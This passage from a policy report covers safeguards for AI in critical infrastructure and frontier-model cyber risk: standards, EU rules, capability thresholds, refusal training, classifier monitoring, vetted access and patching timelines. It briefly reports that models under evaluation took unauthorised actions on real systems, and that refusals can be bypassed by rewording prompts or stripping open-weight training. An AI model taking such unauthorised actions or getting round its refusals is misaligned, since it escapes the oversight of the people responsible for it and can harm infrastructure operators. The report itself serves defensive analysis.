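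The backup also has to be safe at the moment it takes over. Pulling over made the Cruise crash worse. Stopping to ask for help is reasonable for one Waymo, but it blocked intersections when many did it at once. This is easier at a waterworks, where there are minutes to respond and the same few safe responses nearly always work.

A monitor also protects only against dangers that engineers can express as a limit on something measurable. The chlorine monitor would not detect a controller that damages a filter over several months. Detecting that damage would require another limit, and each new limit adds equipment that can fail or cause a false alarm.

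### Standards for AI in cars, aircraft and industry

Committees have been trying for several years to adapt existing standards to learned components. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared aviation standards with the way developers build machine-learning systems and set out what a new standard would need. The table lists the main documents and their status.

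| Field | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industry in general | ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety | Published January 2024; guidance, not requirements |
| Cars, when nothing breaks but the car meets a situation it can't handle | ISO 21448 | Published 2022; not specific to AI |
| Cars, AI components | ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024; a preliminary specification |
| Aircraft, machine learning | ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 |
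| Aircraft, European rules | EASA's proposal on trustworthy AI | Proposed November 2025; not yet final |

The aircraft standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the end of December and schedules a study of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for June 2027. Developers of aircraft controllers trained this way will therefore have less guidance than developers of image classifiers.

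The European aviation regulator EASA (2026) classifies AI by whether it only processes information (level 0), assists people (level 1), acts under human oversight (level 2), or operates with little or no human involvement (level 3). The proposed rules cover levels 1 and 2. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, the agency had not published its replies by September, and a second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 so far appears only in a discussion paper.

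EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on a tool. If an engineer independently checks everything an AI tool produces, the tool itself may need no approval. This is sensible as long as the engineer actually does the checks. In Uber's test car, a person was supposed to check everything the car did but did not.

### Rules for operational technology and critical infrastructure

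The main guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) in the United States and allied countries is a voluntary document CISA published in December 2025. CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly concern office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety certifications OT requires. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it.

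A waterworks could ask an operator to approve only unusual changes, since involving a person in every decision would defeat the purpose of a controller that acts 288 times a day. If 2% of decisions fell outside the normal range, the operator would review about six a day and would have time to consider each one.

CISA also wants vendors to disclose what AI their products contain and to tell customers when they find signs that it can give bad advice. Its guidance on judging whether AI is worth using is less convincing. In a fictional example about an AI system that predicts when a generator will fail, the only risk listed is replacing parts too early, although missing a failure could be much worse.

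The European Union has binding rules, but most do not yet apply to safety-critical equipment. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure or of certain regulated products. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness.

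The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery will get equivalent requirements under its own law, also by August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management.

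The amended law also exempts some systems for longer. A supplier that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares owners from replacing working equipment, but it also gives suppliers a reason to delay improving equipment that already stays in use for a long time.

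Deciding which systems count as safety components is harder. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI meant only to improve performance has no safety function. The chlorine controller could be classified either way, because its owner might install it to save chemicals, but a wrong dose could make people ill. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the route to high-risk status as narrow because a system must meet several conditions at once.

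The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | AI that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | AI that analyses traffic but changes nothing |
| AI that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | AI that warns a grid control centre of likely outages |

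The examples in the last row are hard to tell apart because both tools give operators information about trouble on the grid. The Commission reasons that the warning tool is only one precaution among several and that a false warning does not cause an outage. But a missed warning can contribute to one, as happened in 2003 when FirstEnergy's alarm program went silent. A tool classed as "not high-risk" may therefore still need a backup.

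### Evidence that these measures reduce harm

Researchers have rarely compared accident rates with and without a particular safeguard, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

| Measure | Evidence that it helps | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Certification as a whole | Very few fatal accidents on airliners | Engines, training and air traffic control also improved; regulators certified the 737 MAX |
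| Runtime assurance | Saved pilots of F-16 fighters | Hitting the ground is an unusually easy danger to define |
| Separate protection system | Shut down the Saudi plant during the Triton attack | The attackers had made a mistake |
| Staged release | CrowdStrike's faulty file reached millions of machines because the company skipped it | One case; works only if the fault shows before the next stage |
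| Manual fallback | Restored power in Ukraine and limited damage to US water systems | Nobody measured what would have happened without it |
| Formal verification | Found unsafe advice in the ACAS Xu networks | Laboratory result on an early prototype |
| Safety cases, shadow mode | They can reveal errors before use | No good measure of accidents prevented |
| CISA's guidance, the AI Act's high-risk rules | None yet | The guidance is recent and voluntary; the rules do not yet apply |

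The most direct evidence comes from the F-16. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted these fighters with a system that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, perhaps after losing consciousness in a tight turn, the system rolls the wings level and climbs. It waits until the last safe moment to intervene, so pilots have little reason to switch it off. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system monitors a human pilot, but it would work the same way if a learned component were flying.

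Evidence on the safety of learned components themselves will build up slowly, because serious accidents are rare. Owners could learn faster by counting how often a monitor or protection system has to intervene, but few industries publish such counts. If a hundred waterworks each had one intervention a year, their combined records would be enough to notice within months if a new version of the controller were twice as error-prone.

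### Does strict certification delay safer equipment?

Delays in approval can lead to deaths if the new equipment is safer than what it replaces. PilotEye, which uses neural networks to spot other aircraft, drones and birds, shows how long approval can take. Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, by the company that supplies the networks, says its partner Avidyne applied for US certification in December 2021, with European approval planned for the same time. By June 2025 regulators had completed two of four audits, and AIN (2025) reported that the company expected a certificate by the end of that year, four years after the application. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later mentioned early 2026 as a possible date for an AI traffic detector.

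PilotEye is a strong case for the critics because it adds to existing protection. AOPA, an association of private pilots, describes it as a backup to other traffic-avoidance systems. Many of those systems can't detect a glider without a transponder, but a camera might. If PilotEye misses the glider, the pilot is about as safe as without it, unless the pilot has come to rely on it and stopped looking out. It is unclear how much of the four years was due to regulators' demands and how much to the difficulty of building a good product.

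*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Kalra and Groves, compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of its scenarios, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. This finding is hard to apply because confirming a 10% difference in deaths takes billions of miles of driving. Waymo's record suggests that the benefit can be much larger than 10%, but establishing that took years of supervised driving and gradual expansion.

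Whether more testing is worth the delay depends on how bad a hidden flaw could be. Suppose a device would prevent ten deaths a year, and two more years of testing might uncover a flaw that would otherwise kill 500 people. Twenty people would die because of the delay, so it is worthwhile if the chance of finding such a flaw exceeds 4%. If the owner instead releases the device in stages and can withdraw it after at most 50 deaths from the flaw, the chance would have to exceed 40%. A staged release can therefore replace some of the testing before approval, but only if the owner can notice a flaw and withdraw the device quickly.

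How strict certification is can also depend on what the equipment does. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration created a simpler approval route for optional devices that could make small aircraft safer. An advisory tool that leaves existing safeguards in place could reasonably follow a similar route. A learned controller that replaces a safeguard, or that thousands of plants would install in the same month, should have to meet the full requirements, because its mistakes would be harder to catch and could happen at many plants at once.

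## Testing AI models before release and preparing the defenders

Certification covers AI that owners install in their own equipment, not models that attackers run elsewhere. Developers can test such models before release and control who uses them, but this protection weakens once a similar open-weight model appears, which in 2026 has taken roughly four to seven months. Many industrial plants cannot install fixes that quickly, so their owners also need defences that work against attackers with very capable models.

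### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

Leading AI companies have published rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how they apply these rules to cyber attacks. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

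The companies start with a severe outcome, describe how an attacker might cause it, and look for the step where AI would help most. The table applies this method to an invented attack on water systems.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A criminal group stops water treatment in 20 towns and demands a ransom |
| Bottleneck | The group can break into office computers but doesn't understand industrial controllers |
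| Capability threshold | The model lets people with no industrial experience do a specialist's work |
| Test | People with and without the model attack a simulated plant; the model also tries alone |
| Safeguard | The public version refuses such requests; only vetted defenders get the full version |
| Test of the safeguard | Outside experts try to get the dangerous help anyway |

The bottleneck matters because a model adds little risk by helping with something the group can already do. If this group lacks only knowledge of controllers, a model that writes better phishing emails adds almost no risk.

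Most companies base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, and they usually set two kinds. One covers models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other covers models that can complete an attack alone. A company could instead base its threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but a model trained with more of it is not always more dangerous. It could also set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. That would address the risk directly, but nobody can estimate the probability reliably.

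OpenAI's policy, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, has two levels. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A model can reach "Critical" by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A model meets Meta's first cyber threshold if it can take over a company-sized network protected by best practices such as fully updated software and multi-factor logins.

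GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range shows how much a model's classification depends on the wording of the rules. Given only an objective, the model found its own way through a network that specialists had hardened, which closely resembles OpenAI's description of the Critical level. But the network had no security staff and lacked recent updates, so OpenAI could argue that it was not a hardened target. The missing updates would also disqualify the network under Meta's example. Companies have not agreed on what counts as best practice in security or how much uplift is "significant", so each interprets its own rules for its own product.

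No single test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so companies combine puzzles, cyber ranges, trials with human participants, and attempts by security experts to get dangerous help from the model. They often test before adding safeguards to see what the model can do, afterwards to see how much the safeguards help, and again close to release, because late training can change the model. Tests also need to be isolated, because in 2026 some models under evaluation took unauthorised actions against real systems on the open internet, as the NCSC warned in August.

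### Thresholds that are too high, too low or too late

A threshold based on well-protected networks is too high for much of the American water sector, where many systems lack even basic security. A model could help attackers disrupt these systems long before it could take over a fully updated company network. Several companies reduce this problem by setting more than one threshold. Microsoft's "High" level, for instance, covers giving people with low to medium skill meaningful help with disruptive attacks, including those on critical infrastructure.

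Most thresholds also focus on beginners. The Frontier Model Forum points out that they generally contain little about skilled, well-funded groups, which can do the most harm. A state's hacking team might learn nothing new from a model but use it to attack 50 plants in the time that five once took. A test of how much the model teaches beginners would not measure this increase in speed.

A threshold that is too low hinders defenders. A model meets Microsoft's lowest level if it can gather public information about cyber threats, which almost any chatbot can do. If a company applied its strictest safeguards at that level, a plant engineer could not ask whether a newly published flaw affects the plant's controllers.

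A threshold can also take effect too late, even if it is set at the right level. Suppose a company needs three months to build new safeguards, and the length of the tasks its models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026. Task length would grow by 56% in those three months. The company should therefore start building when a model reaches about 64% of the dangerous level, just as the waterworks' chlorine monitor has to act before the water reaches the safe limit.

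Even that margin would have been too small in the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved much faster than the trend. Tests can also become too easy before anyone has a replacement. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI's staff had planned to use Zero Energy for several months, but the two Astra models solved it as soon as AISI tried them. AISI cautions against treating any one benchmark result as a precise measure of ability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

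### Refusals, monitoring and vetted access

Developers train models to refuse tasks such as writing ransomware. This training changes how a model responds but doesn't remove the ability, so a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes bring it out. Refusals hindered the participants in the RAND trial, none of whom was an expert attacker. Refusals probably slow professionals less, because professionals know which parts of an attack look innocent when requested separately.

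Companies therefore also monitor their models. A classifier is a second model that checks questions and answers for signs of an attack. A linear probe needs less computing power and looks for patterns in the main model's internal activity that tend to appear when that model is about to produce something harmful.

Monitoring is difficult in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. Suppose an AI company receives a million cybersecurity questions a week, of which 100 come from attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers' questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Reviewing everything an account has asked over several weeks gives a better idea of the user's purpose, but an attacker can spread the work over many accounts.

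Anthropic detected the 2025 spying campaign only after the attackers had broken into several organisations. Refusals and monitoring may have prevented attacks, but there is too little public evidence to say how many, partly because an attacker who gives up leaves little trace.

Vetting lets a developer give trusted defenders abilities that it withholds from everyone else. OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in April 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. It later reserved the strongest defensive functions of GPT-5.6 for the programme's members, as SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports. OpenAI also says that users who want broader access to GPT-6.2 Astra must pass an additional security review.

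Checking applicants is slow, and the checks can fail because credentials can be fake, people change jobs, and an employee of a trusted company may misuse its access. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements. This is a serious problem for water systems, since a utility with three employees may need the help most and be least able to fill in the application. Developers could address this by vetting the equipment makers and security contractors that serve hundreds of small utilities.

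### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations, including major technology companies and more than 40 others, early access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. By 22 May they and Anthropic had found over 10,000 flaws in important software that were rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Techzine reports that the internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical.

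Someone has to confirm each of these many flaws, tell the software's maintainer, write a fix and get it to users. If this took one skilled person two days per flaw, 10,000 flaws would take about 90 years of work. Anthropic says that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and fix flaws.

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Companies have a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, because publishing them would help attackers. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how serious the flaws are, so the total of 10,000 deserves less weight than a count of completed fixes would.

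Schneier also called it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. A test by the security company Semgrep gives this some support. It measured how well models detect a common flaw in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a piece of data. On a score that combines missed flaws and false alarms, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got 39% and the best Claude model tested, Opus 4.6, got 37%. The test did not include Mythos, but Semgrep's co-founder told SC Media that Mythos stood out for turning flaws into working attacks and that no open-weight model came close. Schneier and Anthropic could therefore both be right, he about finding flaws and the company about restricting the model.

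Early access seems to work best when the organisation that finds a flaw can also fix it. Two British pilot schemes used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A waterworks that finds a flaw in its controller usually needs the manufacturer to fix it.

### How long the head start lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can often remove an open-weight model's refusal training, and the developer cannot restore it or ban those users. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

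The time between the release of a closed model and the release of a similarly capable open-weight one is therefore the time defenders have to prepare. Several groups have estimated this gap for cyber ability.

| Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|
| AISI, models released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| NCSC, December 2026 | 4–6 months |

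The research group Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored about as well on a set of cyber benchmarks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra in May or June 2027.

AISI's estimate of the gap depends on the kind of test. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The long attacks are closer to what worries infrastructure owners, but AISI has fewer of them and considers that comparison weaker. The gap in months is also a poor measure of how much weaker the open-weight model is. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, which had improved a great deal in those months.

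Open-weight models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts would help if the model failed at random, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

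Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models has made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. That goes too far, because a six-month delay helps anyone who can install fixes in that time, as cloud companies and browser makers usually can. For owners of industrial equipment, the delay may end before the fix arrives.

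### What the AI Cyber Challenge showed

AI can find software flaws and write fixes for them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this in a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours, without human help, searching real open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted.

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and fixed 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 fixes for them. On average, a fix took 45 minutes and each task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found only 37% of the planted flaws and fixed 25%.

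The systems fixed 43 flaws, which is 68% of those planted and 80% of those they found. Both figures combine the work of all seven systems, so a company that installed only one should expect worse results.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined how difficult the contest was. They found that fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, could detect 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model. It detected 75% of the flaws in C programs but only 17% of those in Java programs, so AI had more to add in Java.

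Reliability mattered as much as clever methods. The winning team scored 393 points to the runner-up's 219, mainly because its system kept running while the second- and third-place systems stopped partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run without interruption.

They also warn that a fix can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. When they had two ordinary AI tools write fixes for the same flaws, people had to check the results by hand, which took two weeks of one person's time. Some of the fixes that passed the tests were incorrect. A bad fix in a photo library might crash the program, but in a controller it could stop a pump, so an owner has good reason to test a fix before installing it.

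### Why a fix reaches a plant so late

Writing the fix is a small part of the work for industrial equipment. In this invented timetable, only the first figure comes from the competition:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Write a fix | 45 minutes |
| Manufacturer tests it on every affected controller | 4 weeks |
| Owner works out which of its controllers need it | 1 week |
| Owner or contractor tests it on a spare controller | 2 weeks |
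| Plant waits for its yearly shutdown | 6 months on average |

The whole process takes about 33 weeks, longer than the six to seven months that Epoch AI estimates open-weight models take to catch up. If the plants' shutdowns are spread evenly over the year, only about 40% of the plants would have the fix by then. An AI that wrote fixes instantly would save 45 minutes. A manufacturer that used AI to test fixes faster might save weeks, and a plant with a second controller that can keep it running during updates would not have to wait for a shutdown.

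The timetable also works only if a fix exists. Makers no longer support some controllers, and a change to a certified protection system may need a new safety assessment. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* adds that small utilities often lack the money, expertise and sense of urgency to fix old systems, some of which need custom solutions.

AI can also help attackers turn a published fix into an attack on anyone who has not installed it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had done this with fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the browser's source code but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks against six releases for about $1,000 each. An industrial plant that waits months for an update gives attackers much longer than the days or weeks that Firefox users typically wait.

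### What operators can do now

Owners can take the most useful measures for OT without knowing which flaw an attacker will use. The first is to remove controllers from the public internet. Staff and contractors who need remote access can log in through a separate gateway, which the owner can update without stopping the plant. Some owners don't know that their controllers are exposed, because a contractor set up the connection. The August 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA therefore tells owners to begin with an inventory of their Siemens controllers and to share the advice with contractors.

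The next step is to separate OT from office IT, with a buffer zone between them and one-way links for data that only needs to leave the plant. The agencies also recommend multi-factor logins for remote access and regular checks for unexpected changes to the controllers' programs. Separation limits what an intruder who steals an office password can do. It would help against AI as well as people, because both need a connection to send commands. However, a technician's laptop that moves between the two networks can still carry an attack across.

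Owners should also assume that some attacks will succeed. Suppose an attacker erases the programs of all 12 controllers at a waterworks, and two technicians each need three hours to restore one controller. They will finish in 18 hours. If the town has ten hours of stored water, staff must run the plant by hand for at least eight hours. A rehearsal would show whether enough people know how to do this, whether the valves still turn, and whether anyone can find the saved programs. It would also test the three-hour estimate, which may be badly wrong if nobody has tried restoring a controller.

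Owners need to keep backups of their programs where an attacker cannot reach them, for example offline, and check that the backups work. Maersk had a copy left after NotPetya only by luck.

Spare parts matter if an attack destroys equipment. Neighbouring utilities sometimes share spares to save money, which works when breakdowns happen at random. If ten waterworks share two spare controllers and each needs a spare on one day in 1,000, more than two will almost never need one on the same day. But if all ten use the same type of controller, an attack on it could disable them all at once. Owners therefore need a separate plan for such an attack, perhaps keeping enough spares to run the most essential pumps.

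### The British advice of December 2026

After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. According to Help Net Security, he advised them to reduce their internet exposure, watch continuously for intruders, protect administrators' accounts, and plan how to isolate and recover their systems. Organisations should also replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, update or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have broken in. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh acknowledged none of this was new and said only the urgency had changed.

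Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws within hours, which is hard for plants because, under the American advisory, owners should test every update before using it on working controllers. Owners can do both if they fix internet-facing gateways and firewalls within hours and keep the controllers behind them out of reach until the next shutdown, when they can be updated. Owners whose controllers face the internet directly must either rush the update or leave the flaw open, which is another reason to disconnect those controllers.

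The NCSC dealt with 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. It expects attackers to be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure on a large scale, according to Computer Weekly. Disconnecting and updating systems protects best against known flaws, and less against a dishonest employee or an attack carried in a supplier's own software, as NotPetya was.

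### Voluntary testing or legal duties

Much government testing depends on the cooperation of AI companies. AISI tests American models before release because their developers give it access. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a 30-day government review before the release of the most advanced models. It assigned agencies including the NSA, NIST and CISA to develop classified tests of cyber ability. It also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure owners can voluntarily coordinate to repair flaws.

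Voluntary arrangements can change quickly, which helps when AI is improving fast enough to complete AISI's hardest cyber range on the first attempt. A law that named a particular test could be out of date before it took effect. Cooperation also gives governments access to expertise they lack, since most specialists work for the companies. A slow approval process could keep a useful model from defenders, although developers can avoid much of this problem by giving defenders early access during the review.

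Under a voluntary system, the least careful company can undo the work of the others. If five developers build models with the same dangerous ability and four restrict theirs, attackers will use the fifth developer's model. Competitive pressure also gives companies a reason to interpret vague thresholds in their own favour. CSIS therefore argues that the US government should require a review of every new model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would limit the review to about 30 days and require strong justification for any longer delay.

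A legal duty to test models before release would set the same minimum for every developer in a country's jurisdiction, and a regulator could punish those who ignored it. But if the duty applied only above a certain level of computing power, it would miss a smaller model that was unusually good at cyber attacks. The law would also have little effect on a developer abroad that published its model's weights, and companies might treat the tests as paperwork, as the people who prepared the Nimrod safety case did. The best compromise may be to require independent testing by law but let a technical body choose and replace the tests.

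The case for legally requiring AI companies to report incidents is stronger than the case for requiring approval before release. Reporting costs little and does not delay a useful model. An AI company may also see a pattern of attacks that no single victim can. If an attacker uses one account to probe 40 waterworks, each may notice only a few failed logins, while the company can see the whole campaign. Its report could warn the waterworks before the attacker breaks into one of them.

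The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California's SB 53 places a similar duty on large developers. In Britain, the AI minister announced in October 2026 that the government would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the plan contained no new powers, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, and that any reporting duty might fall only on the victims.

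Governments need to require reports from both victims and AI developers, because victims fail to notice some attacks and developers can't see what attackers do with open-weight models in private. Someone also has to compare the two sets of reports. Near misses should be reported and compared in the same way as attacks that cause damage, because they are more common and can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. The Monterrey attacker never reached the control systems, but the files from the attempt are some of the best evidence available on how AI helps someone look for a way into a water plant.
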